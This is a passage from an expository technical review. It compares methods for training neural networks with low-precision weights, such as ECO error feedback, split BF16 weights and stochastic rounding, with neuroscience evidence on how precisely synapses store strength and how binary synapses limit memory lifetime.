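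Suppose an E4M3 weight is 1. The next value up is 1.125, and the midpoint is 1.0625. Let β be 0.9 and η 0.01, and let the gradient be −5 at every step, with the momentum already at −5. In exact arithmetic the weight would rise by 0.05 per step, while round-to-nearest alone would leave it at 1 forever. With ECO, the last line of the algorithm multiplies the error by −11.1:

| Step | Momentum after the gradient | w′ | Stored weight | Error e | Momentum after the correction |
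|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.0 | 1.050 | 1 | 0.050 | −5.56 |
| 2 | −5.5 | 1.055 | 1 | 0.055 | −6.11 |
| 3 | −6.0 | 1.060 | 1 | 0.060 | −6.67 |
| 4 | −6.5 | 1.065 | 1.125 | −0.060 | −5.83 |

While the weight stays at 1, the correction exactly cancels the decay of the momentum, so each gradient adds another −0.5 to the momentum. In step 4 the weight moves too far, the error becomes negative, and the correction shrinks the momentum. Over a long run the weight jumps by 0.125 every 2.5 steps on average, which is the correct 0.05 per step.

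Nikdan and colleagues prove a general version of this. The quantity

w − ηβm/(1 − β)

follows plain gradient descent with no rounding of its own, although the gradients still come from the rounded weight. In the example it starts at 1.45 and reaches 1.65 after four steps, a rise of exactly 4 × 0.05. In effect a high-precision weight still exists, but the computer stores it as a combination of the 8-bit weight and the momentum.

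ECO only approximates training with master weights. An exact correction would also include the error from the previous step, which would have to be stored separately. ECO instead assumes that the previous error equals the current one. In a test with a 30-million-weight model, the two errors were close in size and direction, especially at low learning rates.

The momentum stays in FP32. Nikdan and colleagues count 12 bytes per weight for Adam with master weights and 9 with ECO, where each running average takes 4 bytes and the weight takes 1. FP32 is probably necessary for the momentum. If the learning rate in the example were 0.0001, the momentum would have to grow to about −625 before the weight moved, while each gradient added only −0.5. In BF16 with round-to-nearest, the momentum would get stuck at −256, where adjacent values are 2 apart, so updates would be lost in the momentum instead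 of the weight.

### Why the error stays bounded

Take a single weight whose loss curves upwards with strength h, and suppose that every rounding adds a random error with variance σ². If the rounded weight is the only copy, these errors accumulate, and at each step the gradient removes only a fraction ηh of the weight's distance from its best value. Without momentum, the variance V of that distance settles where

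V = (1 − ηh)²V + σ²

which gives V ≈ σ²/(2ηh) when η is small. A lower learning rate weakens the pull towards the best value but leaves the noise as it was, so the error grows. Nikdan and colleagues show that momentum does not change this result, and compare the variance of the rounded weight under three schemes as η approaches zero:

master weights: σ²

rounded weights alone: σ²/(2ηh)

ECO: σ²/(1 − β²)

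With β = 0.9, h = 1 and η = 0.001, these come to σ², 500σ² and about 5.3σ². ECO's error stays bounded because later updates compensate for each rounding error.

The growth with 1/η depends on the assumption that a tiny update causes as much rounding noise as a large one. When a weight sits on a fixed grid, stochastic rounding adds less noise for smaller updates, and the noise floor derived earlier stays constant as η falls. In Nikdan and colleagues' FP8 experiments, however, the grid can change during training because the largest weight in each row sets the scale for that row. When that weight changes, the computer rounds the whole row again, which adds noise even to weights that have hardly changed.

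*Learning under Quantization for High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) also finds a disadvantage in rounding the master weights. Its guarantees then require stricter limits on the learning rate and include additional error terms.

### Tests of ECO

Nikdan and colleagues trained six language models with 30 to 800 million weights, each on 100 tokens per weight. The forward pass used FP8 weights and activations in the linear layers. The table gives the final loss for three of the models.

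| Stored weights | 30 million | 430 million | 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, with a BF16 forward pass | 3.324 | 2.646 | 2.531 |
| FP32, with an FP8 forward pass | 3.325 | 2.649 | 2.534 |
| FP8, round-to-nearest | diverged | diverged | diverged |
| FP8, stochastic rounding | 3.401 | 2.838 | 2.947 |
| FP8, ECO with round-to-nearest | 3.364 | 2.724 | 2.605 |
| FP8, ECO with stochastic rounding | 3.332 | 2.654 | 2.540 |

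With stochastic rounding, ECO's loss was 0.24% to 0.37% above the BF16 baseline across all six model sizes. Stochastic rounding alone did much worse, and its 800-million-weight model had a higher loss than its 430-million-weight model. Both methods store the same number of bits, so the difference comes from the error feedback. ECO works less well with round-to-nearest, because the rounding errors are biased and therefore cancel less in the momentum.

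They also trained Gemma-3 1B, a small Google model, from scratch on 40 billion tokens, and a mixture-of-experts model with 2.1 billion weights that uses 4 of its 32 experts per token. In the second model, only the experts were in FP8. In both models, ECO clearly beat stochastic rounding alone and came close to training with master weights.

The hardest test for the number format was fine-tuning DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a model with 16 billion weights, with the weights stored as 4-bit integers and one scale per matrix. Simply removing the master weights made training diverge under both rounding rules, but with ECO the training loss matched that of training with master weights. The scores on six benchmarks also matched, but they are weaker evidence because no method changed any score by more than two points.

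Going from 12 to 9 bytes per weight reduces static memory, which holds the weights and optimizer state, by 25%. Many large runs also keep an accumulated gradient in FP32, which adds 4 bytes to both totals, so the reduction is from 16 to 13 bytes, or 19%.

### Splitting a weight into two numbers

*Collage* (Yu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) replaces the FP32 weight with two BF16 numbers that add up to the weight. The forward and backward passes use only the first number, and the second holds the remainder left by rounding the weight to BF16. In the earlier example, where the first number is 0.0200195 and each update adds 0.00001, the second number reaches 0.00006 after six updates. The seventh update brings the sum closer to the next BF16 value, so the first number becomes 0.0201416 and the second becomes −0.000052.

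In a GPT model with 6.7 billion weights, this gave a validation perplexity of 11.13, the same as FP32 master weights, compared with 12.18 for BF16 weights alone. An older type of language model, BERT, needed more. Its training recipe multiplies the average squared gradient by 0.999 at each step, which BF16 rounds to 1, so old values never fade and the updates become too small. The results for BERT-base after the first phase of training show how much each stored number matters:

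| Weights | Adam's averages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | BF16 | 8.67 |
| BF16 | FP32 | 6.23 |
| two BF16 numbers | BF16 | 5.99 |
| two BF16 numbers | BF16, with two numbers for the squared gradient | 5.26 |
| FP32 | FP32 | 5.26 |

More precise averages helped a lot, but they did not make up for imprecise weights.

The correction can be stored in fewer bits than a second BF16 number. The rounding error is at most half the gap between neighboring BF16 values, and the rounded weight determines that gap, so the correction doesn't need its own exponent. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an 8-bit integer to record where in that range the error lies, which gives a 24-bit master weight. For a weight of 0.02, this reduces the gap between values from 0.000122 to about 0.0000005. Updates of 0.00001 then add up almost exactly, though updates below about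 0.00000024 are still lost.

### Low-precision optimizer states

Adam's two FP32 averages take twice as much memory as the master weights. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues describe earlier methods that stored each average in 8 bits, and a 2023 method that used 4. Their own method stores the averages as 8-bit integers, with a shared scale for every 32 values. Before rounding, it takes the square root of the average squared gradient and applies a different function to the momentum, which spreads the values more evenly across the available levels. Without this step, training a GPT-2 model diverged.

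With both the 24-bit weights and the 8-bit averages, a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.265, compared with 3.263 for standard Adam. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama model on mathematics also gave nearly the same accuracy, 74.98% and 75.09%. *Clean* (Rakhshan, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) compresses the state of a more complex optimizer. For a 1.3-billion-weight model, it uses less than half the optimizer memory of Muon, a popular alternative to Adam.

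These methods save memory but still keep a high-precision copy of the weights. Combining them with ECO may be difficult, because ECO uses the momentum to store rounding errors as well as past gradients.

### Chance, larger steps and larger batches

Stochastic rounding doesn't require storing any extra numbers. It worked well for BF16 weights in the runs by Ozkara and colleagues, but poorly for FP8 weights in the ECO tests, where each random jump is much larger.

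Adding uniform noise of up to half the gap between representable values, then rounding to the nearest value, is equivalent to stochastic rounding. Shang cites a 2026 proposal for training with noise scaled to the gap. Noise in the forward pass serves a different purpose. In *Log-Normal Multiplicative Dynamics for Stable Low-Precision Training of Large Networks* (2025), random changes to the weights made GPT-2 training with 6-bit inputs behave almost exactly like BF16 training. Without the noise, the weights grew larger, but final performance was similar.

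Another approach is to change each weight by a percentage, so that updates grow with the weight, as the gaps between floating-point values do. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2021) used such updates in *LNS-Madam* for weights on a logarithmic scale. Percentage changes cannot move a weight away from zero or change its sign, so Liang, Loeschcke and colleagues (2026) add them to ordinary Adam updates in *M+Adam*. They compared several methods, all with BF16 weights except for the FP32 baseline. One of these methods, Kahan compensation, is closely related to the two-number scheme. The table gives the perplexity for each method.

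| Method | 350 million weights | 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 weights | 15.96 | 14.01 |
| BF16, round-to-nearest | 19.16 | 15.64 |
| BF16, Kahan compensation | 18.76 | 14.85 |
| BF16, stochastic rounding | 18.72 | 14.35 |
| BF16, M+Adam | 16.61 | 14.14 |

The large gap between stochastic rounding and FP32 at 350 million weights conflicts with Ozkara and colleagues' results, and it nearly disappears at a billion weights. Weight precision may not be the only cause of the gap, since the BF16 runs also kept Adam's averages in BF16. Even with M+Adam, storing weights very coarsely raises perplexity. The billion-weight model's perplexity was 16.71 with FP8 weights and FP8 products, and 17.69 with NVFP4 weights.

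Larger batches average more gradients before each weight update, which reduces the noise in the gradient. But Adam's steps remain about the size of the learning rate, so rounding still removes the updates unless the learning rate rises too. To change the weight of 0.02, a step of 0.00001 would have to be about six times as large in BF16, and about 100 times as large on Shang's 8-bit grid.

When Yu and colleagues doubled the batch size for a 125-million-weight GPT model, the perplexity gap between BF16 and FP32 weights grew from 0.61 to 0.74. In the 4-bit fine-tuning test, training without master weights diverged even though each update combined gradients from 16 passes. Adding up gradients over several passes also requires a gradient buffer precise enough not to lose small terms. *SWALP* (2019) averages the low-precision weights over many steps instead, but the average needs its own storage.

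### Stored bits per weight

The table shows the number of bits that must be kept from one update to the next. It leaves out the accumulated gradient, which takes 8 bits in Peng and colleagues' recipe, 16 bits in Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues' recipe, and 32 bits in DeepSeek-V3.

| Scheme | Weight and correction | Optimizer averages | Total | How small changes survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Adam | 32 | 64 | 96 | in the master weight |
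| DeepSeek-V3 | 32 | 32 | 64 | in the master weight |
| ECO, 8-bit weights | 8 | 64 | 72 | in the momentum |
| ECO, 4-bit weights | 4 | 64 | 68 | in the momentum |
| FP8 weights with stochastic rounding | 8 | 64 | 72 | by chance |
| BF16 weights and averages with stochastic rounding | 16 | 32 | 48 | by chance |
| Two BF16 numbers per weight | 32 | 32 | 64 | in the second number |
| The same, with two numbers for the squared gradient | 32 | 48 | 80 | in the second number |
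| M+Adam, BF16 | 16 | 48 | 64 | through steps that grow with the weight |
| Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues | 24 | 17 | 41 | in the 8-bit correction |
| Peng and colleagues | 16 | 24 | 40 | in the 16-bit weight |

ECO reduces the total by 24 to 28 bits per parameter by accumulating small weight changes in the momentum. The momentum needs no extra bits for this because it was already in FP32, with precision to spare. DeepSeek-V3 keeps the master weights but saves 32 bits per parameter by storing Adam's averages in BF16.

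A weight split into two BF16 numbers still takes 32 bits. This method saves memory by storing the running averages in BF16 and by using the first number directly in the matrix products, so that no separate working copy is needed. M+Adam uses 16 fewer bits for the weight but 16 more for a third running average, unless it compresses that average.

Stochastic rounding reduces the stored state. It replaces the missing bits with random numbers, which the computer can discard after use, and relies on many updates to average out the noise. Larger batches move part of the accumulation to the gradient buffer and use more data for each update, but they don't reduce anything listed in the table.

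The two schemes with the smallest totals, 40 and 41 bits, save bits mainly by compressing the optimizer's averages, and both still keep at least 16 bits for each weight.

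## How finely a synapse's strength is set and how long it lasts

The precision of a synapse can mean how many distinguishable strengths it has, how small a single change can be, or how long a change lasts. In a computer, the number format determines the first two together, and the third hardly matters because a stored weight keeps its value until the next update. A synapse, by contrast, might have many possible strengths but change only in large jumps, or it might change in tiny steps that fade within a day.

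### Pairs of synapses with a shared history

Many excitatory synapses sit on dendritic spines, which are small protrusions with a round head and a thin neck on the branches (dendrites) where a neuron receives its input. Spines with larger heads have larger contact areas and more AMPA receptors, and the sending neuron has more packets of transmitter ready for release at these synapses. Researchers therefore use head volume, which they can measure in electron microscope images, as a stand-in for the synapse's strength.

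*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) examines how precisely a synapse's history determines its size. It compares pairs of synapses that one axon, the output fibre of a neuron, forms on the same dendrite. Both synapses receive the same spikes and sit on the same stretch of the receiving cell, so they should have nearly the same history. If plasticity depended only on this history and worked without noise, they would be the same size. The measured difference in size includes noise in plasticity, measurement error and any differences in history, so it gives an upper bound on the noise.

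Bartol and colleagues reconstructed every synapse in a 6 × 6 × 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming new memories. The block contained 287 complete spines, including 10 pairs in which one axon connected to two spines on the same dendrite. Two other rats provided seven more pairs. For each pair, they calculated the coefficient of variation (CV) of the two spine head volumes, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The median CV was 0.083, and small spines matched as closely as large ones. When an axon's synapses were on different dendrites, the CV was 0.39, and their sizes were no more alike than those of random pairs.

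They then calculated how many sizes with this much noise would fit into the 60-fold range of head volumes. Each size gets an interval wide enough to contain 69% of the spines that plasticity aims at that size. For a bell curve, this means 1.015 standard deviations on either side of the mean, so each size is larger than the one before by a factor of

1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015 = 1.1685

and the number of sizes is

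N = log(60) / log(1.1685) = 26.3

which corresponds to log₂(26.3) = 4.7 bits. Requiring 76% instead of 69% gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits. The steps grow with the size of the spine, as the gaps between floating-point numbers do. There are between four and five sizes per doubling, about as many as in the 8-bit format E5M2, which has four.

The calculation assumes that plasticity can set a spine to any size in the range, and it doesn't show that spines cluster at 26 particular sizes. The sample is also small, although 17 random pairs would match this well only about once in 5,000 tries. The paired spines were within a few micrometres of each other, so local conditions may also have made them similar. In one case that Bartol and colleagues left out, three synapses shared a single swelling of the axon, and the middle spine was clearly larger than its neighbours, perhaps because more transmitter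 was available there.

A single spike reveals little about a strength set this precisely, because many spikes release no transmitter at all. If each spike causes a release with probability p, the number of releases after n spikes has a CV of √((1 − p)/(np)). Getting this down to 0.083 takes

n = (1 − p) / (p × 0.083²)

spikes, which is 1,306 for p = 0.1 and 145 for p = 0.5. At one spike per second, that is about 22 minutes and 2.4 minutes. Other sources of noise would make it longer. Bartol and colleagues conclude that plasticity must average over many spikes. They suggest that CaMKII, an enzyme that potentiation requires, does the averaging, since it adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours.

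### Counting the same spines again

The 2015 method depends heavily on the largest spine, and it counts sizes in parts of the range where there are no spines. Adding one very large spine from an older data set would raise its count to 39. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), Samavat, Bartol and colleagues therefore recounted the sizes in the same block by sorting the spines into bins. The first bin starts with the smallest spine and includes every spine whose CV with it is below 0.12, the median for the block's ten pairs. Each later bin starts with the smallest remaining spine and follows the same rule. This gave 24 bins, with a standard error of 5.4, and the very large spine would add only one more.

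Samavat and colleagues then computed the Shannon entropy, which takes into account how often each size occurs:

H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of spines in bin i. The result was 4.1 bits, as much as 17 equally common sizes would give. If all 24 bins were equally full, it would be 4.59 bits.

The median CV probably rose from 0.083 to 0.12 because Samavat and colleagues divide by N − 1 when they calculate a standard deviation, not because the synapses were noisier than first thought. For two values, this gives a result √2 times as large as dividing by N, and 0.083 × √2 is 0.117. The choice also affects the earlier estimate, since the 2015 formula gives 19 sizes, or 4.2 bits, with a CV of 0.12.

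The count of 24 is also a high estimate, because the bins are only as wide as the median difference within a pair. Half the pairs therefore differ by too much to share a bin, even though the two synapses in a pair are supposed to have the same strength because of their shared history.

The number of distinguishable sizes can also change. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* used the same approach and found that potentiation increased the storage capacity of synapses in another part of the rat hippocampus.

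### Spine sizes across species

Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected published spine measurements from several mammals, including humans. They calculated the entropy of the sizes from their mean and spread, and estimated the noise from molecular fluctuations inside a spine rather than from differences between pairs of spines. They estimated that head volume and surface area each hold about 2 to 3 bits, or 5 to 11 distinguishable states, and that spine length holds 4 to 5 bits. If the noise were half as large, each figure would be one bit higher.

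Karbowski and Urban found that in most of the brain regions they covered, spine volume and area had 90% to 100% of the highest entropy possible for spines of that average size, which they see as a sign of efficient storage. But entropy only measures how varied the sizes are, whether or not the variation is related to experience. Spine length has the most entropy, yet neck length matched poorly within the pairs that Bartol and colleagues studied, so much of the variation in length is probably unrelated to the synapse's history.

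### All-or-none jumps

An electron microscope image shows a synapse at one moment, while recordings from slices of living tissue show changes in strength as they happen. These recordings usually combine many synapses, so potentiation (the strengthening of synapses) looks gradual. In *All-or-none potentiation at CA3-CA1 synapses* (1998), Petersen, Malenka and colleagues recorded from what appeared to be single synapses in the hippocampus. They found that each strengthened in one sudden step, though the synapses differed in how much stimulation they needed first.

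O'Connor, Wittenberg and Wang extended this to depression in *Graded bidirectional synaptic plasticity is composed of switch-like unitary events* (2005). They lowered the stimulating current until it seemed to excite only one axon, which in this pathway usually makes a single contact with the receiving cell. They stimulated the axon once per second and paired some of the stimuli with a voltage shift in the receiving cell. A large shift could cause potentiation, and a small one could cause depression.

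They recorded 21 increases and 12 decreases. On average, the current in the receiving cell rose from 5.9 to 12.1 picoamperes in an increase and fell from 11.8 to 5.5 in a decrease. The best estimate of a transition's duration was zero seconds, with a 90% confidence interval of up to 51 seconds. Potentiation came after 8 pairings on average and depression after 61, but the number varied a lot between synapses. Added together, these scattered jumps reproduced the smooth curves that O'Connor and colleagues saw when they recorded from many synapses at once.

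They also tested whether synapses have a level between weak and strong. A synapse at a middle level should be able to either strengthen or weaken.

| Protocol | Tried first | Tried after the opposite change |
|---|---|---|
| Potentiation | worked in 6 of 9 synapses | worked in 12 of 12 |
| Depression | worked in 1 of 7 synapses | worked in 7 of 10 |

Most synapses therefore seem to have started at the weak level, where they could not weaken further, and a few at the strong level. When O'Connor and colleagues reversed a change, the synapse's strength overshot its starting point no more often than expected by chance. Overshoots should have been more common if synapses had started at a middle level. The samples are small, but both tests suggest that each synapse has two levels, or one bit.

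### How two levels could fit with 26 sizes

A twofold jump crosses more than four of the 26 sizes that Bartol and colleagues inferred, so it is far coarser than the steps between sizes. Variation between synapses may explain part of this discrepancy. O'Connor and colleagues found that the weak and strong levels differed from synapse to synapse, so a population of two-level synapses could show a wide range of strengths. But if each synapse had its own arbitrary levels, two synapses from one axon on one dendrite would not match so closely, so something in their shared history or surroundings must also adjust the levels.

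That adjustment may be slow. O'Connor and colleagues followed each change for 1 to 21 minutes, while the size of a spine in an electron microscope image can reflect days or weeks of plasticity. They suggest that more continuous changes follow the sudden steps. A synapse could then switch quickly between weak and strong while slower processes set the strength of each level.

The recordings could also have missed small changes. Spikes released transmitter about 54% of the time, so by the formula above, the average of 100 responses has a CV of about 9% from failed releases alone. Changes of a few per cent would have been undetectable against this noise. Twofold is only the average size of the jumps that O'Connor and colleagues detected, and synapses may also make smaller changes.

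The animals and conditions also differed. O'Connor and colleagues used slices from rats 13 to 21 days old, mostly at room temperature, and induced the changes artificially. The rats in the electron microscope study were 55 to 65 days old. Testing these explanations would require following the strength of individual synapses through several changes over days.

### Drift without learning

Yasumatsu and colleagues (2008), in *Principles of Long-Term Dynamics of Dendritic Spines*, studied whether spines change size without any activity to drive them. In slices of hippocampus, they blocked the sodium channels that neurons need to fire spikes, along with the NMDA receptors and calcium channels that trigger plasticity. The spines kept growing and shrinking. *Intrinsic Spine Dynamics Are Critical for Recurrent Network Learning in Models* summarises the result as a random walk. For a head volume of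 v cubic micrometres, the change after t days has a standard deviation of about

(0.2v + 0.01) √t

Ishii, Nagaoka and colleagues (2018), in *In Vivo Volume Dynamics of Dendritic Spines in the Neocortex*, measured changes in living adult mice. They imaged 754 spines in the visual cortex, usually every two days. Some of the variation came from measurement error and from rapid fluctuations that don't build up over time. To estimate this part, they imaged other mice every ten minutes for an hour, and then subtracted its variance from the total. The remaining slow change over two days had a standard deviation of

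0.198 v^(2/3) + 0.0081

The table gives the standard deviation from each formula for three head volumes, as a percentage of the volume. The two-day values for slices assume that the random walk continues at the same rate.

| Head volume (cubic micrometres) | Slices with activity blocked, 1 day | Slices with activity blocked, 2 days | Living mice, 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | 57% | 70% |
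| 0.1 | 30% | 42% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 33% | 32% |

Ishii and colleagues did not block activity, so their figures include any changes caused by experience. Spines changed almost as much in slices where activity was blocked, so much of the change in living mice may also happen without activity, although the slices came from a different brain region and younger animals. *Abnormal intrinsic dynamics of dendritic spines* provides more direct evidence from living mice. Blocking NMDA receptors and calcium channels sharply reduced the formation of new spines in a stimulating environment, but spines continued to appear and disappear.

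Genes also affect the drift. In mice without the *Fmr1* gene, a model of fragile X syndrome, the part of the slow change that depends on spine size was 40% larger.

At the rate measured in slices, a spine of 0.1 cubic micrometres would drift by 17% in about eight hours. That is the gap between neighbouring sizes in the 2015 estimate. Such fast drift is hard to reconcile with the closely matched pairs. If two such spines drifted independently, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of 42% after one day, and this would keep growing, but the median difference in the ten pairs that Samavat and colleagues used was only 17%. Shared activity may keep pulling the two spines back to the same size, neighbouring spines may drift together, or drift may be slower in the adult hippocampus.

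Drift can produce a wide range of sizes by itself. If P(v) is the share of spines with volume v, a random walk of this kind changes it according to

∂P/∂t = ∂²/∂v² [D(v) P(v)], with D(v) = (0.2v + 0.01)²/2

The distribution stops changing when D(v)P(v) is the same at every volume, so P(v) is proportional to 1/(0.2v + 0.01)². Even without learning, this gives many small spines and a long tail of large ones, which is roughly what anatomists find in real tissue. The spread of sizes is therefore weak evidence that synapses store information in their size. The match between paired spines is better evidence, because independent drift would make their sizes diverge.

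In the living mice, small spines tended to grow and large ones to shrink, while those of about 0.12 cubic micrometres stayed the same size on average. Over time, this would reduce differences in strength between synapses unless something renewed them.

### Which kind of precision each experiment measured

| Experiment | Strengths one can tell apart | Size of a single change | How long a strength lasts |
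|---|---|---|---|
| Bartol and colleagues | about 26 across the population | – | – |
| Samavat and colleagues | about 24 across the population | – | – |
| Karbowski and Urban | 5 to 11 across the population | – | – |
| Petersen and colleagues | – | one all-or-none step up | – |
| O'Connor and colleagues | two per synapse | about twofold on average, up or down | at least 1 to 21 minutes |
| Yasumatsu and colleagues | – | – | drifts by about 30% in a day without activity |
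| Ishii and colleagues | – | – | changes by about 50% in two days |

The two drift figures are for a head volume of 0.1 cubic micrometres.

The size of a single change matters most for whether updates are lost, but it is also what we have the least evidence about. A training step often changes an artificial weight by less than a thousandth of its value, while the jumps detected at single synapses averaged about twofold. If synapses can change only in such jumps, the brain can't learn by adding small changes directly to their strengths. It would have to make the jumps at random with suitable probabilities, or accumulate small changes somewhere else before making a jump.

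None of these experiments measured hidden synaptic state, the chemical or structural variables that affect a synapse's future changes but not its present strength. *The fate of hippocampal synapses depends on the sequence of plasticity-inducing events* describes a case where strength alone did not predict how long spines survived. A day after potentiation, the spines' calcium responses and head volumes had returned to their starting levels, but over the following week these spines were more likely to survive than others on the same branch. Depression also left no lasting change in volume, but it shortened the spines' lives. Molecules at the synapse may have preserved a trace of the earlier event, or continued activity in the surrounding network may have protected some spines.

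## Learning by chance jumps between a few synaptic strengths

A synapse that can change only in large steps could still make a small change on average by jumping at random, with a probability proportional to the change needed. Stochastic rounding updates a stored weight in the same way. The synapse would not need extra storage for small changes, but the jumps add noise, which limits how fast a network can learn and how long it can remember.

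### A desired change of one hundredth of a step

Suppose a synapse has 26 equally spaced strengths from 0 to 1, so that neighbouring levels are 0.04 apart. (This is a simplification. In the estimate by Bartol and colleagues, each size is about 17% larger than the one below it.) Suppose too that some event at the synapse calls for an increase of 0.0004. Round-to-nearest would discard it. Under the stochastic rule, the synapse moves up one level with probability

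0.0004 / 0.04 = 0.01

and otherwise stays where it is. After 100 such events, the expected change and its standard deviation are

100 × 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.04

0.04 × √(100 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.04

The expected change equals the sum of the 100 small increases, but the noise is just as large. About 37% of synapses with this history would not move, 37% would move up one level, 18% two levels, and 8% three or more.

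A neuron adds up the effects of many synapses, which makes the noise less important. If 100 synapses go through the same events and jump independently, their average strength rises by 0.04 with a standard deviation of only 0.004. The same averaging works when the synapses carry different signals. If 100 different inputs are active together and each of their synapses should become slightly stronger, the neuron's total input from them rises by 4, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The neuron's response to the whole pattern is therefore fairly accurate, even though any one synapse may be far from its intended strength.

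Coarser steps require more synapses. If each synapse has only two levels, 0 and 1, each of the same events causes a jump with probability 0.0004. After 100 events, about 4% of the synapses that started at 0 have jumped, and the standard deviation of each synapse's strength is 0.2. Reducing the noise in the average strength to 0.004 then takes about 2,500 synapses instead of 100.

### How new memories erase old ones

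Networks with coarse synapses also forget quickly if they keep learning. Fusi (2021), in *Memory capacity of neural network models*, traces this finding to a project led by the physicist Daniel Amit around 1990 to build an electronic chip that stored memories in artificial synapses. New memories overwrote old ones so fast that the chip's network could hardly store anything. The problem did not appear in theories from the 1980s because they let synaptic strengths grow without limit.

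*Learning in Neural Networks with Material Synapses* (Amit and Fusi, 1994) analysed synapses with a finite number of stable states. The simplest case has N synapses, each either strong (+1) or weak (−1). Each new memory is a random pattern that assigns one of the two states to every synapse, and each synapse takes its assigned state with probability q.

To see how long a memory lasts, pick one and follow it. Its signal is the average match between the synapses and the pattern, counting +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement:

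S(t) = (1/N) Σ E[wᵢ(t) mᵢ]

Here mᵢ is the state that the memory assigned to synapse i, wᵢ(t) is the synapse's state after t further memories, and E is the average over those memories and the random jumps. When the network stores the memory, a fraction q of the synapses adopt their assigned states and match it perfectly. The others match only by chance and contribute zero on average, so the signal starts at q. Every later memory resets a random fraction q of the synapses to states unrelated to the first memory. The rest keep their states, which gives

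S(t) = q(1 − q)^t ≈ q e^(−qt)

where the approximation holds for small q.

The noise is the typical size of a match that arises by chance. For an average of N independent values of +1 or −1, it is about 1/√N. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

SNR(t) = q √N (1 − q)^t

Roxin and Fusi (2013), in *Efficient Partitioning of Memory Systems and Its Importance for Memory Consolidation*, count a memory as lost when this ratio falls below 1. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for t gives the lifetime, measured in new memories:

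t* = ln(q√N) / [−ln(1 − q)] ≈ (1/q) ln(q√N)

For a fixed q, the lifetime grows only with the logarithm of N, because the signal decays exponentially while the noise shrinks only as 1/√N. Doubling the lifetime requires roughly squaring the number of synapses. Amit and Fusi state the limit as log n for a network of n neurons, which is the same up to a constant factor, since n neurons have at most about n² connections and ln n² is 2 ln n.

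| Jump probability q | Initial SNR, a million synapses | Lifetime, a million synapses | Lifetime, 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 9 memories | 24 memories |
| 0.1 | 100 | 44 | 142 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 229 | 1,260 |
| 0.0027 | 2.7 | 367 | 4,200 |

Fusi estimates that the human brain has around 10^15 synapses. If each one jumped with probability 0.5, a memory would be gone after 24 new memories were stored. These figures are optimistic because they assume an ideal observer who can read every synapse directly, whereas neurons have to retrieve the memory from a partial cue.

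Unbounded synapses retain memories for much longer. If every memory adds +1 or −1 to each strength, the signal of an old memory never shrinks and only the noise grows, as √(t/N). The lifetime is therefore about N memories, or a million in the second and third columns of the table. But the strengths then have to keep growing, or the synapse has to make ever finer changes relative to its total range.

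Having more than two levels helps only to a limited extent. Fusi writes that if a synapse has to pass through m states to get from one limit to the other, its memory capacity increases by a factor of at most m². This is because random memories push the synapse up and down, so it takes about m² steps to cross its range. For 26 levels the factor is at most 676, and the lifetime still grows only with log N. Roxin and Fusi add that a large number of levels helps only if strengthening and weakening are finely balanced.

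### Fast learning or slow forgetting

The jump probability works like a learning rate. A high q stores a strong memory in one go, but each new memory then overwrites many synapses. A low q protects old memories at the price of recording new ones faintly. Setting the derivative of (1/q) ln(q√N) to zero gives the value of q with the longest lifetime:

q = e/√N, with t* = √N/e

For a million synapses this is the last row of the table. For 10^15 synapses the best q is about 0.00000009, and the lifetime is almost 12 million memories. The initial signal-to-noise ratio is only 2.7, however large the network, so the memory is barely detectable from the start. Fusi points out that a ratio just above the threshold may be enough to recognise the original pattern but not a degraded version of it.

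Amit and Fusi found that a network can avoid the logarithmic limit if the properties of learning depend on the network's size. One such property is the share of neurons that are active in each memory. If few neurons are active, storing a memory changes few synapses. Amit and Fusi showed that two-state synapses can then store memories with optimal efficiency, provided that weakening balances strengthening. They suggested that such a simple solution would very likely have evolved.

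A network can also mix fast and slow synapses. Suppose that half of a million synapses have a q of 0.5 and the other half have a q of 0.0038, the best value for a group of that size. A new memory starts with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 354 in the fast half. It disappears from the fast half after about eight further memories but lasts for about 260 in the slow half. This is a good compromise compared with the rows of the table, though the memory becomes very faint after the first few further memories. Roxin and Fusi filled the gap between fast and slow with up to 50 groups of graded jump probabilities. In their arrangement, the initial strength and the lifetime both grow roughly as √N.

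Roxin and Fusi lengthened memory lifetimes by having some synapses in a slower group copy the state of their counterparts in the next faster group after each new memory. The slower group has many chances to record a memory while the faster group still holds it, and the lifetime increases in proportion to the number of groups. Roxin and Fusi interpret the groups as brain regions, with the fastest in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. In the related model of *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity*, the long-term store changes only when the short-term store already recognises a pattern strongly. This filters out patterns that do not recur reliably, and the remaining memories can become much stronger in the long-term store than they were in the short-term one.

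### Learning from repeated examples

The memory calculations assume that each random pattern appears once. In training, however, examples recur or resemble each other, and a network can leave its synapses unchanged once its answer is right. Senn and Fusi (2005), in *Convergence of stochastic learning in perceptrons with binary synapses*, asked whether a perceptron with two-state synapses can learn under these conditions. A perceptron is a single output neuron that adds up weighted inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold.

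With continuous weights, a simple rule always finds a solution if one exists. After each wrong answer, it slightly strengthens or weakens the synapses of the active inputs. The proof that this rule always succeeds does not hold for weights with a finite number of states, as *Efficient supervised learning in networks with binary synapses* (2007) points out. With two-state weights, the largest number of random patterns that a perceptron can learn also drops from 2 per input to 0.83, and finding suitable weights is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently.

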